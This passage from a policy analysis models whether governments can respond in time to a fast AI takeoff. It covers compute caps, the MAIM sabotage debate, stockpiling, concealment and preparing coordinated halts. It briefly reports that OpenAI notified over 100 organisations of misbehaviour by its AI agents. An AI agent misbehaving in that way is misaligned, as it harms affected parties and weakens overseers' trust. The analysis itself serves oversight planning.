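The estimates range from 2–3 days to a year, mainly because the measures restrict different amounts of research. The pretraining delay affects one training run at one company. Final training runs use only about 10% of R&D compute, according to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, and the other 90% can stay in use. A waiting period affects only the quality of the AI researchers, and only slightly for most of the takeoff. A compute cap slows experiments, automated researchers and training, all from the first day.

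The time gained also depends on how long the slowdown applies. Anthropic's delay happens once, while Lifland's figures for waiting periods generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement throughout the takeoff. The estimates also refer to different milestones. A 14-day wait delays an SAR by two weeks but superintelligence by more than five weeks, because the delays accumulate.

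elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider caps about as good as lags, or slightly better. Ideally they would combine the two, because caps slow progress immediately while lags have long-term and structural benefits.

Gould and Bostock's result for a 60-day wait falls within Lifland's range for a TED-AI, but this is weak confirmation because both used the AI Futures Project's model. The delays also depend on how soon takeoff occurs in that model. If a TED-AI would otherwise arrive in February 2029, as in Bodkin's version, a cut in January 2027 would slow 25 months of progress instead of six and cause about four times as much delay, provided the cut stayed equally deep.

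### If compute only grows more slowly

A limit on chip supplies may only slow the growth of a project's compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what this would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective training compute, and that algorithms improve with the compute spent on experiments. If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, the growth rates settle into a fixed relation:

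growth of time horizon = k × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Here k is the percentage rise in the time horizon for each 1% rise in effective compute, while λ and β have the same roles as in Jones's model. Both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues treat the coefficient on compute growth as constant. If compute growth halves, time-horizon growth also halves, so the time horizon, which had been doubling every 7 months, would double every 14.

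As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same and only the compute changes. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, as the theory predicts, but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its compute improved the fit. They don't consider the evidence decisive, since it covers only two families.

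In OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, the formula gives 2033 instead of 2029 as the year when AI can complete month-long tasks half the time. The delay is 7 years for AI that completes them 80% of the time. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

In the same model, a single cut in R&D compute delays the project much less than a lasting fall in growth. If compute dropped tenfold and then resumed growing 2.8-fold a year, it would return to its old level after about 27 months. The project would end up about that far behind, but growing as fast as before the cut.

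These forecasts exclude a software-only explosion because algorithmic progress in the main model depends only on compute, not on AI labour. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that their model would become inaccurate once such an explosion began. They also sketch a version with human researchers, in which the main result still holds if workforce growth slows along with compute growth.

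## Which inputs decide who wins the race?

The table below varies only how fast the project grows. The lag is still lognormal with a median of 12 months, and the requirement is still ten doublings.

| Growth | Window in months | Chance of a timely response, spread 1 | Chance, spread 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 6-month doublings | 60 | 95% | nearly 100% |
| First doubling 6 months, shrink factor 0.8 (standard example) | 26.8 | 79% | over 99% |
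| First doubling 3 months, shrink factor 0.8 | 13.4 | 54% | 64% |
| First doubling 6 months, shrink factor 0.5 | 12 | 50% | 50% |
| First doubling 3 months, shrink factor 0.5 | 6 | 24% | 1% |

The 13.4-month and 12-month windows are nearly equal, but the growth within them would look very different to outsiders. A project with a 3-month first doubling and a shrink factor of 0.8 completes about four doublings in nine months. A project with a 6-month first doubling and a shrink factor of 0.5 completes only two in that time, then the other eight in the next three months. The odds in the table are similar because the calculation assumes the lag doesn't depend on what outsiders can see. In practice, they would probably notice the first project much sooner.

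### The ratio of window to lag

For a given spread, the odds depend only on the ratio of the window to the median lag. Halving the median lag therefore has the same effect on the odds as doubling the window.

For a 90% chance of success, outsiders need a window 3.6 times their median lag if the spread is 1, but only 1.5 times if it is 0.3. In the standard example, their median lag can therefore be at most about 7 months with the larger spread, or about 18 months with the smaller one.

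Halving the lag helps most when the race is close. With a spread of 1, it raises the chance of success from 95% to 99% for the 60-month window, from 79% to 93% for the standard window, and from 54% to 79% for the 13.4-month window.

The standard window would be twice as long if the first doubling took 12 months, or if the shrink factor were about 0.975 instead of 0.8. Requiring more doublings could never lengthen the window that much, because the project reaches its ceiling at month 30.

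A published dispute about sabotage depends largely on this ratio. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend mutually assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that might let its owner dominate them. They write that most projections give fully automated AI research months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves "plenty of time to disrupt" it. Five months earlier, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) had argued that waiting for automated research leaves almost no margin, and that the monitoring and speed required seem practically unattainable.

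Outsiders' odds of responding in time vary widely within a window of "months to years". If the median lag is 12 months with a spread of 1, they have an 8% chance with a 3-month window and an 86% chance with a 36-month window. Hendrycks and Khoja's case therefore depends on a short lag as well as a long window. They argue that the lag would be short because intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare attacks as part of their normal work.

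MIRI also doubts that sabotage would achieve enough. It cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI's analyst had seen, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never halted one. MIRI would prefer that states respond to earlier signs, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, because they would then have more time to act.

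### When the window is uncertain too

Nobody knows exactly how long the window is. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A project with a tenth of the computing power it needs would have enough after 25 months at the lowest rate and less than 7 months at the highest.

If the window is also lognormal, with the standard median of 26.8 months and a spread of 0.7, about two thirds of windows fall between 13 and 54 months. The standard example at twice the pace gives a window near the low end of that range, and constant 6-month doublings give one near the high end. The algorithm estimates imply a similar spread, about 0.66, if they mark the middle two thirds of the possibilities.

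The window and the lag may also be related. Their correlation, ρ, runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if long lags tend to come with long windows. (It has nothing to do with the ρ that measured how well labour replaces compute.) Outsiders succeed if the logarithm of the window minus the logarithm of the lag is above zero. If the two logarithms jointly follow a bell curve, this difference also follows one, so the chance of a timely response is:

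P = Φ(ln(T/L)/√(a² + b² − 2ρab))

In this formula, T and L are the median window and median lag, a is the spread of the lag and b is the spread of the window. The next table uses a median lag of 12 months, with a = 1 and b = 0.7:

| Median window in months | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.8 | 71% | 74% | 82% |
| 12 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 32% | 28% | 22% |

With the standard window, uncertainty alone lowers outsiders' chance of winning from 79% to 74%. A correlation of 0.5 between response delay and window length raises it above 79%, because the slowest responses then tend to come in the races that leave the most time for them. But if the typical response is too late, as with the 6-month window, a positive correlation lowers the chance. Outsiders then win only when an unusually fast response coincides with an unusually long window, and a positive correlation makes that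 combination rarer.

Psychologists use the same mathematics to model quick decisions, such as whether a string of letters is a word. In *Linear Deterministic Accumulator Models of Simple Choice*, Heathcote and Love (2012) treat these decisions as a race between mental processes with lognormal finishing times. They argue that it is doubtful that the finishing times are independent when the processes respond to the same stimulus. The same objection applies here, since the project's growth affects both the window and what outsiders notice. However, Heathcote and Love set the correlations to zero when they fitted their model to data, so its good fit doesn't show how much correlation matters.

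### Would fast growth bring a faster response?

The correlation would be positive if slow growth made outsiders complacent, because a long window would then come with a long lag. MIRI warns of "salami slicing", where a project advances in steps so small that none of them clearly justifies a response. The speed-up AI gives researchers rises smoothly, so a government could wait years for an obvious moment to act.

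Fast growth could also produce alarming incidents. Parrack reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its AI agents, and that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have all called for slower development. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) thinks political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world. If he is right, faster AI growth may lead governments to respond more quickly.

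The correlation would be negative if fast growth were harder to see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before rivals clearly understood what had happened. This alone doesn't imply a negative correlation, which requires the lag to be longer when growth is fast. A short window lowers the odds of responding in time even if the lag stays the same.

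That could happen if the growth came from better algorithms, which don't show up in chip orders or new buildings. AI Frontiers cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which attributed the unexpectedly low cost of its R1 model partly to algorithm design. R1's release in January 2025 surprised senior American officials and many AI developers. If outsiders count chips while a project improves its software, they may respond most slowly in the races where they have the least time.

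The sign of ρ may differ between the detection and decision stages. Better algorithms could make detection take longer, while rapid and visible progress could speed up the decision that follows. There is no good reason to assume that these effects cancel out. But with the standard window, even changing ρ from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the chance of success by only 11 percentage points.

### When both sides plan ahead

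A correlation still treats the window and the lag as matters of luck, but both sides can influence them.

A project that expects an embargo can stockpile. In December 2024, the United States announced limits on sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, a vital component of AI chips. In the month before the limits took effect, Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled 7 million of these chips from Samsung, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. *The Closing Window* adds that governments might stockpile computing power themselves if they foresaw a worldwide ban. In the standard example with a fixed window, a reserve that raised the median lag from 12 months to 18 would cut the chance of a timely response from 79% to 65%.

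A threat can also reduce supplies before it is carried out. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) found that trade with Russia fell many months before the later rounds of sanctions applied to it. Trade that was never sanctioned but seemed at risk also fell. They estimate that Russia lost roughly six weeks' worth of imports this way in 2022 and 2023 combined. AI chips probably resemble the memory case more, since they are small, durable and easy to store, but suppliers who feared an embargo might still hesitate to sign long contracts.

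Concealment delays detection. AI Frontiers predicts that states will use secrecy, counterespionage and perhaps disinformation to make their AI look less advanced than it is. Outsiders could compensate by acting on weaker evidence, but they would raise more false alarms. For example, American officials might see China buying large numbers of chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing ahead. Sabotage on that basis could start a conflict over a project that threatened nobody. P(L < T) counts only late responses as failures, so it leaves out the harm done by acting on false alarms.

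A leading country could instead try to make outsiders less afraid by demonstrating restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that adversaries may take extreme preventive action if they perceive American AI as a severe threat, even if it could never shift the balance of power. If the restraint were genuine, a late response would do less harm, but a pretence would only lengthen the delay in responding.

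Outsiders also react to each other. In an example from Carlsmith, a country faces a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Each country would then rather rush if it expects the other to, but may well prefer to wait if it expects the other to wait. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation benefits the players only if everyone cooperates. In such a game, coordination could take a few weeks or fail altogether, depending on what governments expect of each other, so a belief that agreement is impossible could prevent one.

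### Preparing the response

Carlsmith supports "building the brakes", or preparing to restrain AI before deciding whether to do so. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise proposes that governments create the capability for a coordinated halt in advance. Some of this preparation could shorten the final stage of a response. For instance, Carlsmith suggests that countries in an agreement might deliberately build data centres where others could attack them if the agreement broke down.

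Governments could also set the length of the window based on how quickly they can respond. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 forum post, takes the idea from the former Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. It proposes keeping permitted AI at least two to three years away from dangerous capabilities, so that the true time is probably at least one year even if the estimate is badly wrong. If the window has a spread of 0.7, a two-year target gives an 84% chance of at least one year, and a three-year target gives 94%.

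A year may still be too short for the response. If the response lag has a median of 12 months and a spread of 1, and is independent of the window, the chance of responding in time is 71% with the two-year target and 82% with the three-year target.

Such a long window would also require governments to accept less capable models or allow each organisation fewer chips. *AI breakout time* estimates that full self-improvement is only one to two years away at current rates, and suggests destroying the weights (the stored parameters) of some of the latest models. The argument is incomplete because developers would have reason to resist losing their best models and might keep secret copies. *The Closing Window* calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem.

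A timely response may not stay effective, so preparation has to continue after it. Carlsmith assumes the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months. A hidden project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would then catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, but automated research could speed up their improvement. Outsiders would therefore have to keep tightening the limits.

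### Can AI speed up the response?

AI could help outsiders too, by searching satellite images, checking company reports or drafting agreements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building tools for better collective decisions before the need becomes urgent. But such tools may not be enough, as its example of an institutional delay shows. A key American meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason was a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice, which faster analysis would not have shortened.

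Carlsmith makes the related point that restraint is an especially political problem, and so probably harder to solve with automated labour than technical safety research is. Suppose AI can do 4 months' work in a 12-month lag ten times as fast, but the other 8 months depend on people and fixed procedures. The lag then falls to 8.4 months, which raises the chance of success in the standard example from 79% to 88%.

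If the same AI also doubles the project's pace, the window halves and outsiders' chance of responding in time drops to 68%. To get back to 79%, they would need to cut their lag to 6 months. Even if AI did its part of the response instantly, the lag would still be at least 8 months, so they could reach 6 only by changing the slow procedures beforehand.

### Ranking the inputs

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest as in the standard example, with a spread of 1 for the lag. It covers median lags of 12 and 25 months. The 25-month figure is the middle total from the dated cases when the stages run in sequence.

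| Input | Range tried, worst to best for outsiders | Chance with a 12-month median lag | Chance with a 25-month median lag | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median lag | 32 to 6 months | 43–93% | 43–93% | A few dated cases, none of them an AI race |
| First doubling | 2 to 6 months | 38–79% | 15–53% | One company's benchmark scores over a year |
| Shrink factor | 0.67 to 1.19 | 65–99% | 37–96% | A rough estimate from image recognition |
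| Chance that nobody ever acts | 40% to 0% | 47–79% | 32–53% | None |
| Spread of the lag | 1.5 to 0.6 | 70–91% | 52–55% | Mostly emails and computer break-ins |
| Correlation, if the window has a spread of 0.7 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 71–82% | 52–53% | Arguments only |
| Doublings needed | 6 to 20 | 73–82% | 45–57% | Almost none |

The order of the inputs depends on the range chosen for each, and some ranges are better founded than others. The upper end for the lag, 32 months, is the 25-month total plus the time an embargo takes to halve a project's planned compute. The lower end, 6 months, is a guess for outsiders who have prepared well. The range for the first doubling comes from applying METR's upper speed-up of 3 to the standard 6 months, and the range for the shrink factor comes from Forethought's estimate. The last four ranges are guesses.

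The median lag and the two growth rates matter most. Changing the median lag has the largest effect with the shorter lag, but the shrink factor matters more with the longer one, because a 25-month response nearly fills the standard window and any change in growth can decide the race. The spread and the correlation then have little effect because the median lag and the median window are almost equal.

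The inputs also interact. If the first doubling takes 2 months and the shrink factor is 0.67, the window is only 6 months, and the chance of success falls to 24% with the shorter lag and 8% with the longer one. The number of doublings needed ranks last only because growth accelerates. With constant 6-month doublings and a 25-month lag, requiring twenty doublings instead of six would raise the chance of success from 64% to 94%.

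The first doubling has the best evidence of any growth input, although benchmark scores may not track the abilities that would end outside leverage. The shrink factor matters about as much, but forecasters know far less about it, so better data on it would probably improve forecasts most. *The Closing Window* cautions that people may not recognise a point of no return until it has passed, so it advises governments to act before they have clear evidence.

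Outsiders have more control over their own lag than over the other inputs. *The Closing Window* recommends mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, outside audits and perhaps inspectors stationed permanently at AI companies, as at nuclear plants. If such measures cut detection from 6 months to 2, the middle estimate of the total lag would fall from 25 months to 21, and the chance of success in the standard example would rise from 53% to 60%. Legal authority that cut the decision stage from 9 months to a few days would raise the chance to 69% on its own, or to 79% together with faster detection. The 12-month median lag used in most of these examples applies only if outsiders have made both improvements and can act without waiting for a project's supplies to run down.
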